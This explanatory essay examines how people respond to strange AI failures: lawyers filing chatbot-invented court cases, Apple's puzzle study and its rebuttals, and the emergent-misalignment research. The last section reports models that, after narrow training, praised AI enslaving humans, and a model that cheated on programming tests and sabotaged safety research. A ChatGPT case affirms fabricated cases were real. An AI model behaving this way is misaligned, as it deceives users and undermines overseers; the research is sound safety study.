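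He gives two examples from a course with 57 students. One student let an AI design an entire program, which then silently produced wrong results during a live demonstration. The student called this "humiliating" and afterwards took over designing the structure and wrote tests for the AI's code. Another student asked an AI about a statistical method, and the AI praised it, but a fellow student immediately spotted a basic flaw. After that, the student who had asked the AI would ask it what was wrong with an approach before asking whether it was good.

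Both students learned a way to check as well as a reason to be suspicious. But these are a teacher's anecdotes about motivated students, and Komissarov acknowledges that the course had no control group and that nobody has tested the theory on AI errors. He proposes a randomised trial in which people experience failures, receive plain instruction or get no lesson, and researchers observe how they use AI after a delay. The delay matters because protection against misinformation starts to fade after about two weeks.

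The vaccine analogy is a reason to doubt that absurd errors make good teaching material. McGuire's method exposes people to a weaker version of what they will face later. Students who see an AI praise a flawed analysis are seeing a mild case of a problem they will meet again at work. But miscounting the letters in a word is hardly a mild case of giving convincing but wrong medical advice, because the user needs different skills to catch each error. A 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains, which Komissarov cites, found that resistance can spread to arguments the training did not cover. Komissarov wants the trial to test, among other things, whether it would also spread from one kind of AI error to another.

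## Public failures and later behaviour: invented court cases

In 2023, two New York lawyers filed a brief that relied on court decisions ChatGPT had invented. The programmer Simon Willison guessed at the time that the story would spread widely and "inoculate a lot of lawyers" against the same mistake. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) called that guess naive. By November 2026, courts around the world had written more than 2,000 decisions about material that AI had made up.

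Lawyers are a good group for studying the effect of publicity because they were very likely to hear that AI invents court cases, courts punish lawyers who cite them, and legal filings are public. The growing number of such filings doesn't prove that publicity failed, because lawyers now use AI far more than they did in 2023 and more people are looking for invented citations. Better evidence comes from lawyers who filed invented material even though they knew the risk or had just been caught.

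### Mata v. Avianca

The 2023 case was an injury claim against the airline Avianca. The claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT to look for precedents because they had only a limited research subscription, according to *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such decisions kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris. Their brief cited and quoted at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court challenged the citations, the claimant's lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real and it had answered yes, according to *Please Do Your Best Not to Appear in the "AI Hallucination Database"* on the law blog Lowering the Bar.

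Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (quoted in Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

Lawyers made citation errors long before ChatGPT. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) ran an AI checker over excerpts from American appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, and it found more than ten typing errors that the lawyers had missed. A typing error usually means that one digit is wrong in the citation of a real case. Someone who half-remembers a case tends to know that the memory is vague, and can't supply the court, the date and a paragraph of the judge's reasoning. A person who supplied all of that for a case that never happened would be committing fraud, but ChatGPT produces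 it the same way it produces a real citation, by predicting likely text.

An invented case is a non-humanlike failure that looks like an ordinary citation. When a trainee gives a lawyer a full citation, the lawyer can assume that the case exists, because few trainees would risk their careers by making one up. Assuming the same about ChatGPT is projecting human behaviour onto it.

Some of the errors in the database are more ordinary, such as citing real cases that don't support the lawyer's point. Lawyers did this before AI, according to *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026) by Clio, a company that sells legal software.

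### The count and its trend

Marcus's *AI literacy, hallucinations, and the law* put Charlotin's total at 112 in May 2025, and it has grown about twentyfold since then. The December figure comes from Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and the latest figure comes from Vaquill, a company that sells legal data.

| Date | Decisions in the database | Added per day since the previous date |
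|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 112 | |
| Late December 2025 | 712 | about 3 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | about 5 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | about 5 |

The total can only go up, so the daily rate is more informative, and it has hardly changed during 2026. Charlotin noticed the same thing himself. He told Scientific American, for *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*, that the growth had looked exponential in the autumn of 2025 but had since levelled off at 350 to 400 decisions a quarter. (The daily rate is slightly higher than that, perhaps because he also adds older decisions as he finds them.)

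Most of the American entries in the database (885 of 1,492 in October) involved people representing themselves, who may never have heard of the Avianca case. Vaquill counted 587 that involved lawyers: 4 from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from roughly the first nine months of 2026. The database also includes warnings, so not every case ended in punishment.

### Lawyers who knew the risk

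In April 2026, the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who, after learning that he had cited an invented precedent, promised that it would not happen again and then cited "nonexistent cases at the end of the very next sentence," as one justice put it. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a New York foreclosure appeal in which the reply brief contained both an admission of "a serious error" and more fictitious cases.

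Sullivan & Cromwell, one of Wall Street's best-known law firms, apologised to a bankruptcy judge the same April for invented material in a motion. The opposing lawyers had found the errors. In a letter quoted in Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing*, the firm said that it had comprehensive AI policies and training requirements, but that its staff had not followed the policies on this motion.

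One lawyer whose filing contained nonexistent quotations chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. Brinsa, in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, reports that the firm had trained more than 200 employees. When the lawyer learned that the quotations did not exist, he removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases unchanged. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally. The cases were real, so a quick search for their names would not have exposed the problem.

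Penalties have become harsher. In June 2026 a federal appeals court fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. In September, New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer over a murder appeal in which ChatGPT had invented police testimony, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. A lawyer who had learned only that chatbots invent precedents might not have thought to check the testimony.

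These cases show that knowing about the error is not enough to prevent it. They don't show how many lawyers know about it and still make it, and surveys don't help much. *Growing number of lawyers worried about AI errors* (Hilborne, 2026) reports a LexisNexis survey of 543 legal professionals. The share worried about inaccurate or fabricated output rose from 57% at the start of 2024 to 83% in 2026, while the share using AI for legal work rose from 11% in 2023 to 94%. Worry did not stop them from using AI. It may have made them check more, but the published results don't include how often they opened a cited case.

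John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, surveyed 380 Indian law students about checking. About 82% knew that a court could punish them for submitting invented cases. Students who had come across fabricated citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 among those who had never come across one. First-hand experience may teach people to check, but the result fits the reverse explanation equally well, since students have to look up citations to discover that they are fake.

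### The missing denominator

Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a prominent critic of language models, wrote in 2025 that something was "fundamentally wrong" if lawyers still hadn't got the message. The count alone can't support that, because it depends on more than lawyers' care:

recorded cases = filings drafted with AI × share with invented material × share of those that reach the database

Publicity was supposed to reduce the share of filings with invented material. Meanwhile, the number of filings drafted with AI has risen. Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026) reports that the share of law-firm attorneys using AI at least three times a week rose from 27% in 2025 to 47% in 2026. Detection has also improved. Slashdot's *'AI Slop' in Court Filings* describes lawyers who set up alerts for phrases such as "fabricated cases" and send what they find to Charlotin.

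A rough calculation shows that the number of database entries could more than double without lawyers becoming more careless. At the pace Vaquill recorded, 2026 would end with about 460 American entries involving lawyers, 2.2 times as many as 2025. Frequent use of AI grew by a factor of 1.7. If AI-drafted filings grew by the same factor, and an invented citation became 30% more likely to reach the database, lawyers were as careful in 2026 as in 2025. If detection improved more than that, they were more careful. This calculation ignores the delay between a filing and a ruling.

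To measure the error rate, somebody would need to know how many filings lawyers drafted with AI and check the citations in a random sample of them. The published figures fall well short of that. Clio divides about 955 American cases in Charlotin's database by roughly 40 million court cases filed since January 2023, and gets one in 41,000. Clio sells AI tools to lawyers, but it acknowledges the figure's two main problems: it leaves out every invention that nobody caught, and it includes all the cases in which nobody used AI. If lawyers or litigants used AI in a tenth of the 40 million cases and courts caught a tenth of the inventions, the rate would be about one in 420, a hundred times higher.

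*The New Pro Se* (2026) provides part of the denominator for a rate of invented cases among people representing themselves. Its analysis of writing style flagged 13.9% of their recent federal complaints as probably drafted with AI, after subtracting false alarms and excluding complaints written on standard forms. The figure covers only some kinds of case and does not cover complaints filed by lawyers.

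Even a reliable error rate would not show whether publicity worked, because every lawyer could have heard of the Avianca case, which leaves no uninformed group for comparison. According to Fortune (2025), the publicised cases were outliers and the vast majority of lawyers using AI were checking its citations. That could be true, possibly because of the warnings.

### Glue on pizza

A more absurd failure reached a much larger public in May 2024, when Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, included advice to mix glue into pizza sauce to make the cheese stick. The advice came from an old Reddit joke that no cook would have taken seriously. Newspapers and social media users mocked it for days.

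Google's head of search, Liz Reid, responded that month in a post called *AI Overviews: About last week*. She wrote that the company had improved its detection of nonsensical questions, limited its use of satire and forum posts where they could mislead, and added restrictions for topics where the summaries had not been helpful. Anyone who concluded that Google would fix the pizza answer was right, but the changes could not guarantee that other answers were correct.

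The mockery did not stop the summaries from spreading. In July 2025 Google reported that they had more than two billion monthly users, but Google shows them automatically, so this figure reflects the company's decision more than the public's trust. People's behaviour when they see a summary is more revealing. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits.

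People apparently seldom check these summaries against their sources. In a Pew survey later in 2025, 53% of those who had seen such summaries had at least some trust in them, but only 6% had a lot. Many people therefore accept answers that they say they only partly trust, which is sensible for a question like a film's running time. Neither study compared how people responded to correct and incorrect summaries, and neither measured trust before the pizza episode, so they can't show whether the episode improved anyone's calibration.

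### Why people repeat a famous mistake

A recent ChatGPT model still invented legal citations in tests, though some people may think the fault has been fixed. They would have had good grounds to think so in 2024. Liu and colleagues gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight successive default models of free ChatGPT. The share of invented citations fell from around 25% with early models to 1.23% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, but was back up to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. In a brief with 20 citations, all from the chatbot and each equally likely to be false, the chance of at least one invention would be 22% at the lower rate and 74% at the higher one.

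Lawyers may also believe that specialised products have solved the problem. In the LexisNexis survey, eight in ten said they were more comfortable with AI "grounded in legal sources". In *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*, Brinsa reports that an outside lawyer for the insurer State Farm said she had believed that her legal AI tool checked citations itself. It didn't, and invented authorities ended up in eight filings. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites an earlier evaluation in which commercial legal research tools gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of questions. A lawyer who learned from the Avianca case that *ChatGPT* invents cases could have switched to one of these tools and felt safe.

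Others may think it only happens to careless people. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, looked at 114 cases involving lawyers and found that the lawyers overwhelmingly worked alone or in small firms, which might reassure a partner at a large firm. News reports about a lawyer's humiliation also make it easy for readers to blame the lawyer rather than think about their own habits. The LexisNexis survey gives a hint of this, since 83% worried about errors in AI output but only 27% worried that the quality of their own work would decline. However, someone who checks everything could consistently worry about the first and not the second.

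The explanation with the most direct evidence is that checking takes time. Liu and colleagues cite several lawyers who told courts that they had not had time to check, though lawyers facing fines have a motive to say so. Newer models also cite more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to verify. In *The Verification-Value Paradox*, Yuvaraj (2025) argues that the checking lawyers owe the court often takes up most of the time that AI saves them. Time pressure also limited checking in a laboratory study described in Scientific American, where a warning led students to verify ChatGPT's summaries of sources but not its maths.

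If checking 20 citations takes two hours that a lawyer could otherwise bill at $300 an hour, it costs $600. The median payment in the American lawyer cases that record one is $3,000. Considering that payment alone, checking is worth the money only if the lawyer would otherwise have more than a 20% chance of having to pay. A suspension or a lost client would cost far more, but a busy lawyer who has never been caught may not give those risks much weight.

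However, the effort of checking does not explain the crudest cases very well. Finding out whether a decision exists often takes a minute in a free database, much less time than reading it to see whether it supports the argument. The Alabama lawyer had just promised a court to be careful, and a few searches would have exposed the invented citations. Checking is harder for people without a subscription to a commercial database, because the free American collections are missing some real cases. Canada has a free, nearly complete database, and a tribunal there remarked that checking a citation takes only "a simple search".

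Software can reduce the work of checking, but it isn't yet reliable. When Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs, a checker built on GPT-5 found 84% of them, but only 41% of the passages it flagged contained a planted error. A checker using Claude Opus 4.8 raised fewer false alarms but missed more errors. Courts and regulators are also making the check mandatory. Texas has proposed requiring anyone who signs a filing to vouch that its citations and quotations are not fabricated, so the reminder would come at the time of filing rather than from a 2023 news story.

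## How researchers and programmers respond to failures of language models

Researchers and programmers know much more about language models than lawyers do and see them fail more often, so they should be best able to learn from a strange error, and to some extent they are. When Apple's researchers reported in June 2025 that leading AI models failed on classic puzzles, a critic pointed out within days that some of the puzzles had no solution, and other teams soon reran the tests.

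Expertise helped less in other ways. Some people took sides over Apple's paper without examining it. After another experiment changed a helpful model into one that proposed inviting Nazi leaders to dinner, researchers explained the result by attributing a character to the model, which made their picture of it more humanlike. Programmers in a 2025 trial regularly corrected AI's mistakes but still believed it had sped up their work, when it had actually slowed them down.

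### Apple's puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. The models included Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. The researchers chose four puzzles that they could make longer without changing the rules, and used a program to check every move.

The best known of these puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi. The player has to move a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom, from one of three pegs to another, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the minimum. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with somebody else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The other two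 puzzles involve swapping checkers and restacking blocks.

On the easiest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on harder puzzles, but beyond a certain size every model failed almost every time. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to fall sharply at seven or eight disks. Near that point they also wrote out less reasoning than they had on slightly easier puzzles, although they had room for more.

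Marcus welcomed the paper in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* but conceded that many people also fail at eight disks. Two other results were less like human failures. The models still failed at about the same size when the researchers gave them a step-by-step method for solving the puzzle. And Claude could nearly always complete a Tower of Hanoi that takes 31 moves, but failed a river crossing that takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few large river-crossing puzzles in training. They warn that nobody can predict how hard a puzzle will be for a model just from how much computation it requires. Lay users make a similar mistake when they predict it from how hard the task is for people.

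### Unsolvable crossings and output limits

The most widely shared reply was Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). One of his objections was plainly right. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people, yet Apple's team marked models wrong for not solving puzzles of that size. The team later dropped these puzzles. In its revised paper, it calls them only "less suitable" for testing planning, but also points out that models mostly failed from three pairs upwards, including on puzzles that have a solution.

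*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025), a replication done in Spain, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro only on crossings that had a solution. The model reliably got 100 pairs across with a boat for four, but did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three. It struggled when the rules left very few ways to succeed, rather than when there were more pairs.

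Lawsen also argued that models failed the Tower of Hanoi because the full list of moves was too long to write out. Apple's team allowed 64,000 tokens. At Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens per move, 12 disks need about 41,000 tokens and 13 need about 82,000, so the objection is sound for puzzles with more than 12 disks, and the team removed those. But eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens, and models typically made their first wrong move after about 40 of the 255 moves. Lawsen acknowledged that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggested that models end their lists early. That could explain an incomplete list, but not an illegal move near the beginning.

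Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested the same objection by asking Gemini for only a few moves at a time. It still failed at around eight disks. When two copies of the model worked together, they did worse, and often moved disks back and forth legally without getting closer to a solution.

In Lawsen's own small test, models did very well on 15 disks when he asked them to write a short program that prints the moves rather than list the moves themselves, though he says he ran too few trials for firm statistics. Apple's team replied that such programs probably appear in the models' training data, so writing one reveals little about reasoning. Both points can be true, and the lesson for users is that a model that can write the program may still make mistakes when it carries out the steps itself.

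### Many small errors

A sudden collapse doesn't require a sudden loss of ability. Suppose a model gets each move right with the same probability, p, and cannot recover from a mistake. Its chance of completing the puzzle is then p multiplied by itself once for every move:

chance of success = p^(2ⁿ − 1)

| Disks | Fewest moves | Success if each move is 99% reliable | Success if each move is 99.9% reliable |
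|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically zero | 2% |

A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would look competent at the Tower of Hanoi with five disks and incompetent with ten, even though its ability had not changed.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this explanation. In its test, models were given a simple rule for choosing each move and had to produce the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle. The disks' labels were shuffled so that memorised solutions would not work. Accuracy collapsed as the number of moves grew, matching the paper's formula for how small errors accumulate. These errors do not necessarily come from randomness in how a model picks its words, because DeepSeek-R1's accuracy still collapsed at about the same point when Apple's team removed that randomness. A constant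 error rate is a weaker explanation for why Claude could get through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve.

If small errors are the problem, catching them one at a time should solve it. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this with 20 disks, which take 1,048,575 moves. They gave each move to a separate call to a language model and repeated the call until one answer led every other by k votes. If only one wrong answer competes with the right one, the chance that the vote picks the right move is:

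pᵏ ÷ (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

If each proposed move has a 99% chance of being right, requiring a lead of four votes cuts the error rate to about one in 96 million per move. The chance of finishing all million moves without a mistake is then about 99%. The system completed the puzzle without error, using fairly small, non-reasoning models. This shows reliable execution more than planning, because someone must already know how to divide the task into steps.

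Meyerson and colleagues say they deliberately avoided anthropomorphism. They gave each AI agent a single tiny step, rather than a role that a person might have, as designers often do. They also used the kind of error correction that engineers use for computer memory. A strange failure led the researchers to think of the system as less humanlike, which helped them fix the problem.

Later models have also improved without such help, though unevenly. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) gave six models nine kinds of puzzle at increasing difficulty. GPT-5 Pro passed about 80% of the tests and Gemini 3 Pro more than 70%. GPT-5 Pro solved logic problems up to the sixth level but failed the Tower of Hanoi at the fourth, where Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded. All six models solved the easier Rubik's Cube puzzles,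 but only two solved even the easiest sudoku, the opposite of what most people would expect. Some of these failures may be due to formatting, since the checking programs rejected any answer that did not follow the required layout exactly.

More capable models have come out since, so neither study shows the current limits. A commenter on *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, a critique of Apple's paper, complained that people often keep using studies of AI's faults "long after the issue is fixed".

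### Criticism and dismissal

The objections about unsolvable river crossings and output length were useful because anyone could check them. Researchers can determine whether a crossing has a solution, and if output length were the limit, models would fail the Tower of Hanoi at 13 disks rather than eight. Apple's team changed its experiments in response, and later researchers were more careful. For example, *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) used only the Tower of Hanoi because it has a solution at every size.

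Other people dismissed the paper without testing anything. Willison (2025), in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, wrote that he had skimmed it and that it resembled many other trick questions that expose failings in language models. Daring Fireball's *Seven Replies to the Viral Apple Reasoning Paper* (2025) quotes him as saying he had seen "enough well-reasoned rebuttals that I didn't feel it worth digging into". This was sensible because he cares whether models are useful once people understand their limits, and few users need a list of 255 disk moves. But someone who doesn't look into a failure can't know whether it affects work they care about.

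The best-known rebuttal was unreliable. Claude wrote most of it, and Lawsen meant it as satire. It made a correct objection but also contained mathematical errors, some of which he later fixed. In a post quoted by Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, Lawsen said that a researcher had told him that real conference submissions were often about as good, and "that's when I realised I'd messed up". According to Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, many people kept sharing the rebuttal as a serious refutation. They were trusting an argument largely written by an AI in a dispute about whether AI can reason, apparently without checking the mathematics.

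The paper's supporters oversold it too. Marcus says in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper* that more than 150,000 people read his first post about it, and *The Guardian* published an adaptation with a headline about "puzzles a child can do". Anyone who read only the headline would have been misled about where the models fail. A bright child can learn the Tower of Hanoi, but the models did well on the short versions a child would start with and failed on long ones that many adults get wrong.

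Two readers commenting on Marcus's article reported trying the puzzle themselves. One got a correct answer for eight disks from Gemini, and the other got one for nine from an unnamed model. The second added that it had worked off-peak but not at peak times, and wondered whether OpenAI had "tweaked it to make it work". A few informal attempts are weak evidence of a model's success rate. The suspicion about tweaking also makes it hard to correct a belief that the model can't solve the puzzle, because a success then counts as evidence of cheating.

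Some critics explained the models' failures in human terms. Sean Goedecke, a software engineer, argued that models give up on long lists because they "don't want to" write them, and described DeepSeek-R1 as grumbling that the task would be tedious. Lawsen wrote of models making decisions about length. Apple's researchers also used human terms, such as "overthinking" and "reasoning effort", even while arguing that the thinking was partly an illusion. This language can suggest useful tests. If a model fails only because it is unwilling to write a long list, it should succeed when asked for a few moves at a time, but in the Spanish replication Gemini still failed.

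All these reactions come from people who chose to write about the paper. Nobody measured whether it changed which tasks researchers gave to AI or how often they checked the results.

### Emergent misalignment

Researchers did record their expectations before another strange result. In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported training GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant supplying computer code with security holes and not mentioning them. The model then produced troubling output in conversations unrelated to code, including claims that AI should enslave humans, dangerous advice, and Nazi leaders as ideal dinner guests. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

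The trained GPT-4o gave such answers about 20% of the time on eight questions chosen to bring out the behaviour, while the original model never did. On a wider set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the trained model gave them about 6% of the time. The version of the study that *Nature* published in January 2026 reports rates of up to 50% in more capable models. The rate depends heavily on the question and the model, and the trained GPT-4o still usually answered normally.

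Before publishing, the team gave other researchers a list of possible experiments and outcomes that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the hostility to humans and the admiration for Nazis, so their expertise had not enabled them to predict this failure. The survey was small and informal, but it is better evidence than what people say afterwards about what they expected.

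The failure was unlike a human one, since a programmer who gets into the habit of writing insecure code doesn't start admiring dictators. In a control experiment, the users in the training examples said they needed insecure code for a computer security class, and the same kind of code did not make the model misbehave elsewhere. The code could not have caused the failure alone, because the effect depended on the situation in which the assistant supplied it.

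### Explaining the failure with a character

According to the most influential explanations, the training changed which character the model plays. In June 2025, OpenAI's researchers compared the internal activity of GPT-4o before and after such training. They found a pattern that was most active when the model processed the words of morally dubious characters, and called it a "toxic persona". Strengthening the pattern made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it made a misaligned one behave better. Training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour reversed most of the misalignment.

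Anthropic's researchers developed a way to look for such patterns deliberately. They had a model answer questions under instructions to show a trait, such as malice, and again under instructions to avoid it. They then subtracted the model's average internal activity in the second case from that in the first, and called the difference a persona vector. In two small models, how far training moved the model along this vector correlated closely with how much its behaviour changed. The researchers could also use the vectors to identify data likely to cause problems before training on it.

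In early 2026, Anthropic proposed a general theory based on this work. A language model first learns to imitate the many people and fictional characters in its training text, and later training selects one of them, the helpful assistant. If the assistant in the training examples hides security holes from users, the examples give the model evidence that the assistant is a malicious character, and malicious characters also say they want to rule the world. When the user wants insecure code for a computer security class, supplying it implies nothing bad about the assistant.

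On this theory, researchers should ask what sort of person would behave as the model did. Asking this is close to the anthropomorphism that strange failures are supposed to discourage, but it has been useful. In another experiment at Anthropic, a model that learned to cheat on programming tests also began to sabotage safety research. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. This makes sense if we can infer little about a person's character from cheating they were allowed to do. Someone who thought of the model only as a program that copies its training examples would have had less reason to try giving it permission.

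### The case for less humanlike explanations

Ibrahim and Cheng, who measured how often researchers write about models as if they were people, argue that the assumptions behind this language are a deeper problem than the words. A researcher who thinks of a chatbot's flattery as a personal weakness may tell it to be more independent and overlook fixes that don't depend on comparing it to a person. In studies of whether models fake good behaviour, researchers may take expressions of discomfort as signs of inner conflict, when the model could have just learned to produce such sentences. Ibrahim and Cheng also cite a finding that examples made of random tokens can improve a model's answers as much as examples of step-by-step reasoning, which would be odd if written reasoning worked in models as it does in people.

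Emergent misalignment also has a less humanlike explanation, based on the mathematics of training rather than on a character. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues found that bad behaviour in general is an easier solution for training to reach than bad behaviour on a single subject. To get a model that gave only bad medical advice, they had to penalise it for changing its behaviour elsewhere. This explanation is compatible with the persona theory, which offers a reason why so many kinds of bad behaviour go together.

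The two sides are closer than they seem. Ibrahim and Cheng accept that human comparisons have led to real advances and want researchers to use both approaches. One metaphor they recommend is the computer scientist Murray Shanahan's description of language models as playing roles, an idea that is also part of Anthropic's theory. The two sides disagree mainly about how far researchers can rely on the role's apparent beliefs and intentions to predict what the system will do.

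The persona theory can explain too much. GPT-4o answered most of the chosen questions normally after its training, and a supporter of the theory can say that the model was switching between characters. That explanation would fit almost any rate of misbehaviour unless the theory also predicts when the model will switch. A character doesn't explain the failures on the Tower of Hanoi disk puzzles either, since no recognisable personality makes an illegal move 40 steps into a written method. Researchers made progress on emergent misalignment by comparing the model to a person, and on the Tower of Hanoi by comparing it to unreliable computer memory, but they could not tell in advance from the strangeness of a failure which comparison would work.

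### Programmers who correct AI every day

Unlike people who see a single demonstration, programmers who use AI repeatedly encounter its errors in their own work. A trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, suggests that even repeated exposure to errors does not always give people an accurate overall view of AI. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced developers to do 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. When they could, most used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet through the code editor Cursor.

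The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and outside experts in economics and machine learning predicted a cut of nearly 40%. The developers actually took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

These developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and spent time reviewing and repairing those they kept. So people can be careful with individual answers and still overtrust the tool as a whole. Developers can see a bug when it appears, but they can't see how long the same task would have taken without AI. Timing their work corrected their mistake, which showing them more bugs would not have done.

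By February 2026, METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up instead of slowing them down. In a later group of tasks, developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, though neither figure was statistically distinguishable from no effect. METR also considered these results unreliable and probably an underestimate of the benefit, because some developers refused to work without AI and others held back the tasks for which they most wanted it.

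Surveys show programmers using AI more while saying they trust it less. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of about 49,000 developers, 84% used AI tools or planned to, up from 76% a year earlier. The share who distrusted the accuracy of the output rose from 31% to 46%, and only 33% trusted it. The most common complaint, from 66%, was answers that are almost right. Programmers' trust may be well calibrated, since they can run the code and see whether it works. Or their distrust may have little effect on how they use AI, as with the lawyers who worried about errors and used it anyway. The survey can't settle this because it did not observe which code people accepted.

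### Attacks that practitioners do not expect

Practitioners who build AI products may respond differently to a failure they have heard of but never encountered. Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2021), in *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed 15 people who worked with machine learning at companies with fewer than 200 employees, for about 40 minutes each. Participants drew the system they were working on and discussed how somebody might attack it. They also considered particular attacks, such as altering an input to fool a model or deliberately adding bad examples to its training data.

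Everyone mentioned some ordinary protection, such as passwords or encryption. Eight mentioned a measure that would make attacks on the model itself harder, but they had often adopted it for another reason. Some, for instance, had people review the model's output to improve its quality. Seven doubted that attackers had the motive or the ability, four considered security somebody else's responsibility, and nine believed they already had defences. One who worked in medicine asked what anyone could "achieve from that, by fooling our model".

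Several participants understood unfamiliar attacks in terms of familiar ones. One began to talk about cryptographic keys when asked about fooling a model with an altered input. Another thought that poisoning a model's training data would require breaking into Google's cloud, but an attacker may only need to upload a picture or contribute data that the company later trains on. The car owners who blamed ice for a crash caused by a doctored road also substituted a familiar cause for an unfamiliar one, although they knew far less about the technology.

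Some of this dismissal was reasonable. Practitioners have limited time, and Bieringer and colleagues suggest that harmful attacks of this kind may still have been rare in 2021. One participant's reason was weaker. His company let the public upload images, but he was not worried about poisoned data because nobody there had noticed much of it. Another participant had seen plenty of "common criminals doing semi-automated fraud" by exploiting gaps in AI systems, and thought they had probably never heard of adversarial machine learning.

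## Strange failures as evidence in arguments about AI risk

In February 1996 Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, beat IBM's computer Deep Blue in a six-game match. He had noticed that it played aimlessly when it had no piece to win and no king to attack, so he steered the games towards such positions. He wrote afterwards that the machine showed signs of intelligence, but of a weird and inflexible sort. He also wrote that he thought he had a few years left, but Deep Blue beat him the following year.

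People draw opposite conclusions about the dangers of advanced AI from its strange failures. Some think a system that fails at simple tasks is too weak to do much harm. Others see the strangeness as a reason to worry, because a system so unlike a person may lack a person's reasons to keep behaving well. A strange error alone supports neither conclusion, and researchers have hardly tested which one audiences draw.

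### Competence and aims

A failure may change what people believe about a system's competence, meaning how well it does a task. It may also change what they believe about its aims, meaning the outcomes it tends to pursue when it has a choice, whether or not it feels anything. Most errors in failure demonstrations are evidence only about competence.

Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that a chatbot's aims are those of a decent person and that they are not. The listener then sees it miscount the letters in "strawberry". How far this should change the listener's mind depends on how likely the miscount was in each case:

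new odds = old odds × (chance of the failure if its aims are decent ÷ chance of the failure if they are not)

The miscount happened because the model reads text in tokens, which it would do whatever its aims were. The error is equally likely whether those aims are good or bad, so it shouldn't change the odds that they are bad. The same goes for failures on the disk puzzles that Apple's researchers used. By contrast, emergent misalignment, in which GPT-4o proposed Nazi leaders as dinner guests, is at least some evidence about aims, because it was a failure of conduct rather than competence.

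### The argument from alien minds

The best-known argument from the strangeness of AI comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. Yudkowsky warned about anthropomorphic thinking in 2008, and in 2025 he and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that a superhuman AI would kill us all. In a blog post named after the book, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson summarises Yudkowsky's fear that an AI would do this "in pursuit of whatever strange goal it ended up with".

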